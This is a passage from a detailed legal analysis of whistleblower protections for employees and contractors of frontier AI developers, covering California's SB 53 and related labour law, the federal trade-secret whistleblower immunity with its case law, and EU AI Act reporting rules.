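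Lawsuits can take years, so SB 53 also lets a covered employee ask for a temporary court order, for instance to stop a dismissal. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

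The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), or SB 497, also helps some employees. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts, the law presumes that the employee's claim is right unless the employer rebuts it. Published summaries differ on which acts count. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), an analysis of the original bill, links the presumption to section 98.6 of the Labor Code and the state's equal pay law. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* also links it to section 1102.5.

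The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which protects conduct described in Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the code. Chapter 5 includes section 1102.5, so an employee who reports a violation gets the presumption. Two years after SB 497, lawmakers put SB 53's whistleblower provisions in a new Chapter 5.1, which SB 497 does not mention, so a covered employee who reports only a danger probably cannot use the presumption.

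Suppose the company fires the employee 60 days after the report. In version A, a court would start by presuming retaliation. In version B, the employee would need evidence that the report contributed to the dismissal, such as an angry email from a manager. The timing would help but would not shift the burden to the company by itself.

The penalties have a similar gap. An employer who violates section 1102.5 faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. SB 53 did not raise this amount, and its own penalty of up to $1 million does not cover retaliation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue.

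Damages could cost a company far more, particularly if an employee lost valuable equity. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer, as well as court orders and legal fees. Luskin is less sure because SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and she expects litigation over what a successful employee can recover. Greenberg Traurig's reading seems more likely, since SB 53 refers to civil actions and preserves every remedy available under other state laws. But Luskin also points out that SB 53 allows private arbitration agreements, so some cases may never reach a public court.

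Luskin also mentions that California courts already let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, even without a specific whistleblower statute. She was unsure whether SB 53 leaves this claim intact, but its closing provisions state that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. An employee who is not covered might try such a claim in version B, although a court would first have to find a public policy that the dismissal violated.

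### A dismissal at OpenAI

In early January 2026, just after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, one of its senior safety executives. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that she had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in its chatbot. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination* adds that she had been on a leave of absence and that OpenAI praised her contributions.

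These accounts do not show whose explanation is correct. But under the whistleblower laws, the employer's motive matters only if the employee first made a protected report, and opposing a product is not necessarily one. Sexual content is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so the law would not protect even a covered employee who objected to it as dangerous. Section 1102.5 would protect a safety executive who told a manager that the company was breaking a law, such as one on keeping sexual material away from children, but neither account describes such a report.

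If an executive in this position had reported a violation within 90 days before the dismissal, the law would presume retaliation. Citing a reason such as misconduct would not be enough, and the company would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed the executive anyway. Safety staff who object to a decision on ethical grounds, without mentioning any law, get neither of these protections.

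### Which developers the law covers

SB 53's whistleblower provisions apply only to frontier developers, which the law defines by a training threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training that adapts or improves an existing model. Companies seldom publish their totals. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the threshold as of 26 January 2026, and that only OpenAI also had enough revenue to be a large frontier developer.

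Anthropic has since made the question harder to answer. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), presented data on how the company's models had improved. *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), quotes Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, including the later stages of training, and that many used considerably less. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the statement was about most of the Claude models released that year, so the company's most powerful ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

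One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Anthropic also describes itself as one and has published a framework to comply with SB 53. The company would therefore have difficulty arguing in court that SB 53 did not apply to it, although neither fact proves that it has passed the threshold.

Covered employees of a frontier developer may report a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller models. SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk by reference to "foundation models", which can be of any size. For the documents that developers must publish, the law instead refers to "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

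This can reverse the usual advantage of version A over version B. If the model in the example had used fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have required the company to publish a transparency report on it or cover it in the framework, so it would be harder to show that skipping the second test was a violation. But a covered employee could still report the model as a catastrophic danger.

An employee may not know how much computing power the company used, and therefore whether it is a frontier developer. If it is not, SB 53's protections do not apply, even if the employee reasonably believed it was one. Section 1102.5 could still protect that employee, because it covers employees with reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law. An employee who had read the company's published SB 53 framework would have a good argument for believing that SB 53 applied.

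As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build dangerous models below California's threshold. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that AI rules apply to companies that train models with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and also meet a revenue or research-spending test. It suggested that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually make more sense. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change those definitions.

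### How contractors lost their protection

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have protected far more people. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version covered every employee of a large developer, as well as outside firms that helped the developer assess or manage catastrophic risks and those firms' employees. They could have reported to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts also included board members and corporate officers.

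Lawmakers replaced these provisions between 2 and 5 September. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair explained that the changes were large enough that the bill had to return for another hearing on 11 September. The new version introduced the term "covered employee" and no longer covered contractors. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) warned that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection.

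One change since July made reporting easier, by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. But the July version also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" and included models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. The final version requires a single incident and covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

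It is not clear who asked for the narrower protections. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved. His spokesman acknowledged that the senator had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The legislature released letters from opponents who objected to the early whistleblower provisions, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

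Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the limit to the newspaper. He said that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the limit but identifies a better argument for it. The people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are usually best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. This could matter a great deal if the Attorney General's office has few AI experts to sort serious warnings from weak ones.

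The argument works reasonably well for the hospital salesperson in version B, who has only a second-hand account of the trials. It does not work for contractors, because an outside red-teamer may understand a model's dangers better than most of the developer's employees and may have run the test that revealed them. Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is also weaker than it appears, since SB 53 protects reports to officials and people inside the company, not to competitors or newspapers.

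Governor Newsom's working group on AI regulation recommended broader protection, covering all employees, contractors and third parties, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the broadest scope best protects whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Luskin objects to the exclusion of consultants and external auditors, and prefers a proposed federal law that would cover independent contractors. The critics have the stronger case on who may report, because lawmakers could have kept out poorly informed reports by requiring good evidence, without excluding some of the people most likely to have it.

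Some contractors may still have protection. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time could ask a court to treat the relationship as employment. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their contracts with service providers, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies responsible as joint employers. Under Section 1102.5, certain businesses that use workers from a labour contractor also count as employers, which could help agency staff who report a violation.

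Independent specialists will find it harder to use these arguments. In version A, the outside biologists who were supposed to repeat the test would be among the first to notice that the company had released the model without asking them. If they told the Attorney General and the company stopped hiring them, they would probably have no claim under either law.

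## Does federal law shield an insider who hands over trade secrets?

California's whistleblower laws protect an employee's job but do not directly address lawsuits over the disclosure of trade secrets. A developer could bring such a lawsuit against the outside biologists in version A as well as its own staff. The main federal protection is section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code. It gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The section covers many more people than SB 53 does, but it does not mention dangers that involve no violation of law.

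Congress added the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which mainly helps companies by letting them sue over stolen secrets in federal court. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley proposed the immunity, and the Senate Judiciary Committee accepted it without objection, according to *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Wilmoth, 2016). Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who later asked the SEC to fine OpenAI, said at the time that lawsuits against whistleblowers were becoming a favourite way for companies to silence them.

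Insiders have more reason to fear a civil lawsuit than prison. Theft of trade secrets carries a sentence of up to 10 years, but the prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. A person who sends a test result to a regulator will rarely meet both conditions. In a civil case, the company does not have to prove an intent to profit.

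### Who may disclose a secret, and to whom

The immunity protects "an individual", according to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It therefore covers employees on the test team, their colleagues in marketing, former employees, and outside biologists. The word probably excludes companies, so a testing firm that sent its client's secrets to the Attorney General might not be immune, even though its staff would be.

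The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. Before 2016, the federal trade-secret statute exempted only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the violation. The current text has no such condition, so the employee in version A could write to California's Attorney General or its Office of Emergency Services without first working out which one enforces SB 53. A member of Congress probably counts as a federal official. The European AI Office, nonprofit evaluators such as METR, and journalists do not qualify as recipients.

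An employee may also disclose a secret to an official "indirectly", for instance through a lawyer. The lawyer does not have to represent the employee already. Federal law lets employees show a lawyer the secret itself if they are investigating a suspected violation, which should reassure those who worry about showing a lawyer their non-disclosure agreement.

The statute requires the disclosure to be "in confidence" but does not define the phrase. A private letter to the Attorney General should qualify, especially if the sender states that it contains trade secrets, while testimony at a public hearing would not. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), a federal court in California refused to dismiss a company's case partly because it could not yet tell whether the employee had complained to a state agency in confidence.

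The violation only has to be "suspected", so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have immunity. Almost any law can be the one violated. Foley's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers*, a law firm's comparison of the first two rulings, describes one court applying the immunity to an ordinary discrimination claim that involved no fraud against the government or investors. A breach of SB 53 should therefore count. Version A fits the statute well, because the employee could give the Attorney General the hidden passage to show that the company skipped the second test it had promised.

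The statute also lets people include a trade secret in a document they file in a lawsuit or other proceeding, if they file it under seal so that the court keeps it from the public. An employee who sues an employer for retaliating over a report of a suspected violation may give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case, but must file every document containing the secret under seal and must not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

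### The notice that employers must give

An employer must describe the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs the use of trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer in that contract to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. The rule covers contracts made or updated since 11 May 2016 and treats contractors and consultants as employees. A frontier developer's standard non-disclosure agreement should therefore state that both the test team and the outside biologists may disclose secrets to an official or a lawyer.

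A company that leaves out the notice faces a mild penalty. It can still sue an employee who did not receive the notice, but under the federal Act it cannot recover its legal fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) from that employee. In *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017), a federal court in Michigan denied a company both for this reason, according to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020), an advice article for employers. The employee would still have to pay for a defence and might owe ordinary damages.

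### Does the immunity stop a lawsuit early?

In the first reported ruling on this immunity, the court refused to dismiss the trade-secret claims against an employee at the outset. In September 2016, lawyers for the insurance company Unum interviewed one of its directors, Timothy Loftus, about its handling of claims. Later that week he carried boxes of documents and a laptop out of the office. He returned the laptop but kept the documents, which his lawyer said might be evidence for government inquiries into the company. Unum sued him, and Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade-secret claims because he had given the documents to his lawyer.

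At that stage a judge normally assumes that the company's allegations are true and does not hear evidence from the employee. Unum's complaint did not show which documents Loftus had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them, or whether he planned to use them for anything else, so the judge let the case continue. *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016), a legal blog's account of the ruling, concluded that a defendant must present evidence to justify the immunity.

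The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand all the documents to the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to any third party without the court's permission. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, objected in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) that this presumably stopped Loftus from going to the government, which is what Congress wanted to protect. He argued that an immunity should protect people from the lawsuit itself, because the legal costs alone would deter them from consulting a lawyer. Under his proposal, once an employee swears that the disclosure went only to a lawyer or official for a permitted purpose, the company would have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary.

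Menell is right that a defence which works only after a year of litigation will reassure few employees. But an employee who was taking the files to a competitor could swear the same thing, and the company often cannot know what happened to its documents until the court makes the employee answer questions. Courts have mostly put the burden on the employee. WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024) found that they regularly treat the immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove, and cited *Knox Trailers v. Maples*, a 2022 Tennessee ruling, as an example.

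Employees can still defeat a trade secret claim early in a case. Wendy Christian sued the drug company Lannett for discrimination after it dismissed her. During the case she gave her lawyers more than 22,000 pages of company documents, which they produced to Lannett under a court order. Lannett then countersued, claiming she had misused its trade secrets. In 2018 a federal court in Pennsylvania threw out that claim, apparently the first time a judge had done so because of the immunity. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) explains that Christian did better than Loftus because her own lawsuit was already before the court, so the judge could see which violations she alleged and why her lawyers had the documents.

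IPWatchdog concluded from the early cases that a company should sue first, because its complaint then limits what the judge can consider. A year later, an employee named Michael Pircio won early in his case even though the companies had sued first. Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. After prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives in a scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. The companies alleged that he took 57 files after Clearsulting fired him.

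The companies attached to their complaint a letter from Pircio's lawyer stating that Pircio had shared the documents only with his lawyer and, through the lawyer, with government officials. According to *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2021), the letter closely followed the wording of section 1833(b) and supplied the facts that had been missing in Loftus's case. The judge agreed that the immunity is an affirmative defence, but dismissed the trade-secret claims under both federal and Ohio law because the companies' own papers proved that the immunity applied.

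Pircio's case is the most useful precedent for the outside biologists in version A, because he too worked for an outside firm that checked another company's compliance. They should have a lawyer send the passage to the Attorney General and record in writing that nobody else has received it. Even then, they could not count on getting a lawsuit dismissed early. The judge called the circumstances unusual, and a more careful company would leave such a letter out of its complaint. These rulings come from trial courts, so judges in California do not have to follow them.

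### How many files may an employee copy?

The statute doesn't limit the number of documents, but judges look for a connection between each document and the suspected violation. In *Thermo Fisher v. Arthur* (2023), a federal court in Missouri refused to dismiss a claim against an employee who had kept thousands of documents, arguably only a fraction of which related to the company's alleged violations. WilmerHale also cites *Argos v. Young* (2019), in which a court in Georgia held that the immunity did not cover documents unrelated to a product-liability case.

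Employees who aren't lawyers often can't tell which documents prove a violation until a lawyer has read them. Menell recounts that before 2016 some courts made whistleblowers show that they had provided only relevant information, which discouraged reports. That is a good reason to forgive an employee who copies a few irrelevant pages with the relevant ones, but a much weaker excuse for copying a whole server.

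Rahim Ladak downloaded more than 800 confidential documents during his last month at Digital Alpha, an investment firm. In *Digital Alpha Advisors, LLC v. Ladak* (2023), a federal district judge in Nevada, who had heard only from the company, temporarily barred him from disclosing them. Ladak then revealed that he had hired lawyers to present the documents to the SEC as evidence of securities violations. The judge rewrote the order to expressly allow the disclosures that section 1833(b) protects, and Digital Alpha accepted that Ladak could share the documents with his lawyers. The revised order protected the immunity better than the one against Loftus.

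Ladak had less success with his computers. Digital Alpha wanted a neutral expert to inspect them, and he asked to transfer the files to his lawyers and then delete them before the inspection. He feared that the way he had organised the folders would show the company what he was telling the SEC. The judge refused to let him destroy evidence but put the inspection on hold and told the two sides to negotiate. A developer might learn a lot about a confidential report through such an inspection, even if it never won its lawsuit.

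Keeping copies in case they prove useful is also risky. In *Merz v. Thomas*, a North Carolina case, an employee put company documents on a thumb drive and claimed he kept them only to discuss a possible whistleblower lawsuit with an attorney. His contract had a similar whistleblower exception. According to Fox Rothschild's *Court Looks Closely but Sees No Whistleblower Story* (2024), the judge rejected the defence because there was no evidence that the employee had taken the documents to an attorney before the date he claimed to have deleted them.

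In version A, the employee needs to disclose only the hidden passage, which is enough to prove the breach because the framework is already public. Including the full set of test questions would add almost nothing to the report and would give the company a much stronger case against the employee.

### What "solely" means

The disclosure must be "solely" for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation. Whistleblowers often have other motives, such as anger about a dismissal or hope for a better settlement or a reward. If any of these motives cancelled the immunity, it would protect few people.

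FirstEnergy and Clearsulting argued that later evidence might show that Pircio had not acted only to inform the SEC. The judge called this speculation. Even if his motives were not entirely pure, the complaint did not allege that he had disclosed the documents more widely than the statute allows. On this reading, the court looks mainly at what employees did with the secret, which is much easier to prove than why they did it.

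The judge distinguished Pircio's case from *Sorensen v. Polukoff*. In *Sorensen*, the court in Utah protected disclosures to a lawyer and the Department of Justice about possible health-care fraud, but not the alleged use of the same secrets to compete for patients and encourage malpractice claims. Similarly, if an AI employee sent a safety report to the Attorney General and also took the test methods to a new job at a rival developer, the immunity would cover only the report.

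The judge in Loftus's case had been more suspicious and asked whether Loftus might use the documents for anything besides investigating a violation. The reasoning in Pircio's case is more convincing, because the statute lets people disclose secrets to their own lawyers, and people who consult a lawyer usually have interests to protect. But an employee should avoid using the documents as leverage, because threatening to report the skipped test unless the company improves a severance offer would suggest a second purpose, whatever the employee's main concern was.

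### Claims that the immunity does not cover

Section 1833(b) protects people from liability under "trade secret law". A company can add other claims to its lawsuit, and the employee then needs a separate defense to each.

A lawsuit for breaking a non-disclosure agreement is a contract claim, so the immunity does not clearly cover it. The judge held that Clearsulting could not sue Pircio under his contract for a protected disclosure because the contract contained the required notice of the immunity. A company that leaves out the notice loses its chance of exemplary damages but, oddly, might keep a contract claim that it would otherwise have lost.

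Other rules can help an employee whose contract lacks the notice. SB 53 forbids a developer to enforce an agreement that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Other employees can argue that enforcing such an agreement would violate public policy. Littler's *The Purloined Letter* illustrates this argument with *Erhart v. BofI*, in which an internal auditor removed a large volume of confidential files from a bank. The argument is weaker when the information does not tend to prove a crime. For example, a developer that skips a promised test breaches SB 53, but the breach is not in itself a crime.

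**Taking documents and using computers.** The statute does not limit liability for acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". FirstEnergy argued that this left Pircio liable for how he had obtained the files. The judge rejected that argument for trade-secret claims, because it would make little sense to protect whistleblowers when they disclose a secret but not when they acquire it. Other claims can survive. IPWatchdog notes that the court in Loftus's case thought Unum would probably win its claim for conversion, the wrongful taking of property.

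The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is aimed at hacking. Pircio defeated the claim against him under the Act because he used access he already had, even if he went beyond its permitted purpose. The US Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow view of the Act later in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Before *Van Buren*, the company in *1-800 Remodel* was able to pursue a claim under the Act against an employee who took a laptop and forwarded documents to her personal email. The employee in version A is in a fairly good position because they read the hidden passage as part of the job, but someone who borrowed a colleague's password to find it would not be.

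State computer laws may go further. Bloomberg Law's *Insomnia Cookies Advances Most Counterclaims in Manager Wage Row* (2025) covers a Missouri ruling against a manager who allegedly took financial records without permission before joining a lawsuit over unpaid overtime. The court let the company sue him for misusing trade secrets, breaking a non-disclosure agreement and tampering with computer data. A complete defence to the trade-secret claims would not have disposed of the other two.

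Section 1833(b) gives immunity only under trade-secret laws, not under laws on classified information or exports. This could matter in tests related to biological or nuclear weapons, if the government has supplied classified information or the results include controlled technical data. Most private lawyers have no security clearance, so an employee who follows the usual advice to see a lawyer first could disclose classified information unlawfully. Giving export-controlled data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. An employee who suspects that a passage contains either kind of material should report that the company skipped the test, leave out the technical content, and ask the agency how to deliver it.

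A person facing criminal prosecution can invoke the immunity, but cannot force prosecutors to recognise it in advance. In March 2024, according to WilmerHale, the US Attorney's Office for Northern California, whose district includes San Francisco, began offering agreements not to prosecute people who voluntarily report certain crimes, including theft of intellectual property, and admit their own part in them. The reported misconduct must not already be public. The programme would do little for the employee in version A, because SB 53 punishes the company's breach with a civil penalty, not a criminal one.

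The immunity does not stop an employer from firing an employee, so a fired employee in California still needs SB 53 or section 1102.5. The marketing employee who sent the full passage to the Attorney General would face section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets, but could argue that a disclosure permitted by federal law does not violate confidentiality. That argument seems reasonable, but a court might answer that Congress limited lawsuits over trade secrets and left the rules on dismissal to the states.

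### When the danger breaks no law

In version B, where the company followed every rule, SB 53 probably protects the employee from retaliation for warning the Attorney General. But section 1833(b) gives immunity only for reporting or investigating "a suspected violation of law". California law therefore encourages the employee to make a disclosure that the federal immunity may not cover.

The company would rely on those words. SB 53 lists dangers and violations separately, which shows that lawmakers can protect warnings about danger when they want to, but Congress mentioned only violations. Christian, Pircio and Ladak could each name the laws they thought the company in their case had broken, while the court in Loftus's case complained that it was unclear which violation he suspected. None of these rulings extends the immunity to reports of a danger that the employee believes is lawful.

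The employee might look for a violation of SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The published summary may have left out how the model helped the novice. If the employee honestly suspects that this omission made the summary misleading, the immunity covers a report about it, even if the Attorney General later finds no violation. The employee could also take the passage to a lawyer to find out whether the company broke a law, which looks like "investigating" a suspected violation. But an employee who is sure that the company followed the law cannot honestly claim to be reporting or investigating a suspected violation.

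Product-liability law might also support immunity, because a company can be liable for selling an unreasonably dangerous product even if no safety statute forbids the sale. The court in *Argos* denied immunity for documents unrelated to a product-liability case, which leaves room to argue that relevant documents would have qualified. But calling a product a "violation of law" before it has injured anyone is a stretch, and a judge might well reject the argument.

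A covered employee may have a better defense in arguing that they did not misuse a trade secret. The usual claim against an insider depends on a breach of a duty to keep the secret. That duty normally comes from the non-disclosure agreement, and SB 53 forbids the developer from enforcing the agreement against a protected report to the Attorney General. The employee can therefore argue that a confidential report to the Attorney General breached no duty to the company. The employee could also argue that the lawsuit is retaliation, which SB 53 prohibits.

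This argument lets the two laws work together sensibly, because California would achieve little by protecting the employee's job if the company could still sue over the same letter. But SB 53 does not mention trade-secret lawsuits. The company could reply that the legislature voided certain contracts and banned punishment at work, but did not change the ownership of secrets. A federal judge would also have to decide how far a state whistleblower law can affect a claim under a federal statute. The employee probably has the better case, but might have to pay for a long lawsuit to prove it.

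California's trade-secret statute has no equivalent immunity for people who warn of a danger, so it does not clearly protect the employee where federal law does not. A privilege in the state's Civil Code protects many statements made to prompt an official investigation. The employee could invoke it against a claim under state law, but it would not defeat a claim under the federal Act. It also fits version B poorly, because the Attorney General would have no violation to investigate.

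Judges could also fall back on the older public-policy exception to trade-secret law. Before 2016, as Menell explains, courts sometimes excused a disclosure after considering what the information was, why the person disclosed it and how they had obtained it. All three factors would favor a confidential warning about a possible biological weapon from someone who saw the trials at work. But, as with contracts, the employee would have to disclose the information before knowing whether a court would excuse it, and Congress created the immunity largely because that uncertainty kept people silent.

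The employee's position improves if the company retaliates. Firing a covered employee for a protected warning violates SB 53, so the employee now suspects a violation of law and may disclose trade secrets to a lawyer to investigate it. The employee can also include the hidden passage in a complaint filed under seal, since the federal statute does not require such a filing to report a violation. Neither rule would excuse the original letter to the Attorney General if it contained trade secrets.

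The employee can lower the risk by leaving the technical details out of that letter. The letter could say that the model gave a novice real help in the trials and that the company has the full record. If the company claimed that even this result was a trade secret, it would have to show that the result is valuable because competitors don't know it, which is harder than showing that publication would embarrass the company. But the warning would be less convincing, and the Attorney General could not simply demand the redacted text.

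## What does European law let AI insiders report?

European law, like the US federal immunity, protects people who report breaches of the law rather than dangers as such. This limit matters less in Europe, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who thinks a released model is too dangerous may therefore have good reason to suspect that the developer has broken the law. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects the employee from both retaliation at work and lawsuits over the disclosure, while in the US those protections are spread across several statutes.

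### How the AI Act brings in the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act is one sentence long and leaves the details to the Whistleblower Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/1937). According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, the Directive "shall apply" to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them.

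The Directive needed this extension because it does not cover all EU law. The EUR-Lex text, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), covers ten areas, including product safety, consumer protection and privacy, and lists specific laws in an annex. It also covers breaches that harm the EU's finances or relate to its internal market. Lawmakers amended the Directive to include the Digital Markets Act when they passed that act in 2022. They did not do this for the AI Act, so people who report breaches of that Act depend on Article 87.

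Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, had by then had duties under the Act for a year. Insiders could report breaches during that year, but the Directive did not automatically protect them. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describes confidentiality as their main safeguard at the time. The European Commission warned insiders that they were not protected from retaliation if a report breached a non-disclosure agreement, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The Commission's statements refer to the date of the report, so an employee who now reports a breach from spring 2026 should be protected.

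On the same day, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so what an insider reports about one of those models may not yet be a breach.

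### Later amendments and national laws

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act only days before the protection began. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published as EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the AI Act and two other regulations, but not the Whistleblower Directive. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. Wilson Sonsini notes that it did not alter the August 2026 changes for general-purpose models. Employees of frontier developers therefore lose no protection, but someone at a company that sells hiring software may have to wait until the postponed duties apply before there is a breach to report.

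National law is a bigger source of doubt. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly throughout the EU, but a directive requires each member state to pass its own law, and a dismissed employee normally sues under that law. In a 2025 guide for AI insiders, Koivula and Koch reported that every member state had passed a whistleblower law but that these laws did not yet include the AI Act. They also cited a 2024 European Commission report that found problems in several countries, including with the range of breaches their laws covered.

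The problem is most serious in a country that protects only reports about a fixed list of EU laws. If that list still omits the AI Act, an employee could rely on Article 87, and judges must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can. The employer could answer that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A cautious employee would look for a second law that the same conduct breaches. Before August, AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act is a product-safety law and that the Directive therefore already covered it. That argument could still help where the national list is out of date. Some employees will not need it, because the Directive lets member states protect reports about other kinds of lawbreaking too.

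### Who has protection

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers more people than SB 53, which protects employees with particular safety responsibilities. The Directive protects almost anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and people who work for contractors or suppliers. Former staff also qualify, as do job applicants who discovered the breach during recruitment. Citizenship makes no difference, according to the Directive's recitals, which are the explanatory paragraphs at its start.

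In the example, the marketing employee and the outside biologists therefore have the same standing as the test team. In California, the biologists would probably have no claim if the developer stopped hiring them. The Directive forbids retaliation, including loss of business, early cancellation of a contract for services, and blacklisting across an industry.

The law also protects "facilitators", the people who help an insider make a report, and colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of it. It covers companies that the insider owns or works for, so the developer may not punish the biologists' firm for what one of them reported. Koivula and Koch point out that only individuals count as facilitators. A charity that advises an insider therefore does not get this protection, although its staff may.

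An employee who suffers retaliation also has an easier case to prove in Europe than in California. They only have to show that they made a report and then suffered harm, such as a dismissal. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had proper grounds for its action. Unlike California's 90-day presumption, this one has no time limit.

### What the insider must believe

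To be protected, an insider needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. Insiders who make an honest mistake on either point keep their protection, even if an investigation finds no breach. Their motives are irrelevant, according to the recitals. An employee in a pay dispute would therefore have less to fear than under the US federal immunity, with its "solely" requirement. Insiders who knowingly report false information get no protection, and member states must penalise them.

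The insider does not need proof, because the Directive covers reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal a breach. But the recitals exclude unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay. That could be a problem for the hospital salesperson in version B, whose job is no obstacle in Europe but who only heard about the test from others.

### Reporting to the company or to an authority

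Insiders may report internally first or go straight to an authority. Member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the insider sees no risk of retaliation. Koivula and Koch add that insiders don't have to wait for an internal investigation to finish before reporting externally.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. National authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days and normally give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Article 15 protects some insiders who go public after the authority has failed to take appropriate action by its deadline.

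Insiders can report breaches by frontier developers to a national authority or to the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch, whose guide predates the AI Office's own channel, expected reports to a national authority to carry the strongest protection, with the authority passing the case to EU bodies if needed. Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, however, people who report to an EU body qualify for protection under the same conditions as people who report to a national one. Going through a national authority therefore adds little protection on paper, and lets more officials see the secret. Its main advantage is that the Directive's deadlines for external reports legally bind national authorities, whereas the AI Office adopted its own deadlines.

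### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched its AI Act Whistleblower Tool in November 2025. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies and so is not a neutral judge, calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI professionals. AIWI also acknowledged that the Office had yet to prove it could enforce the law.

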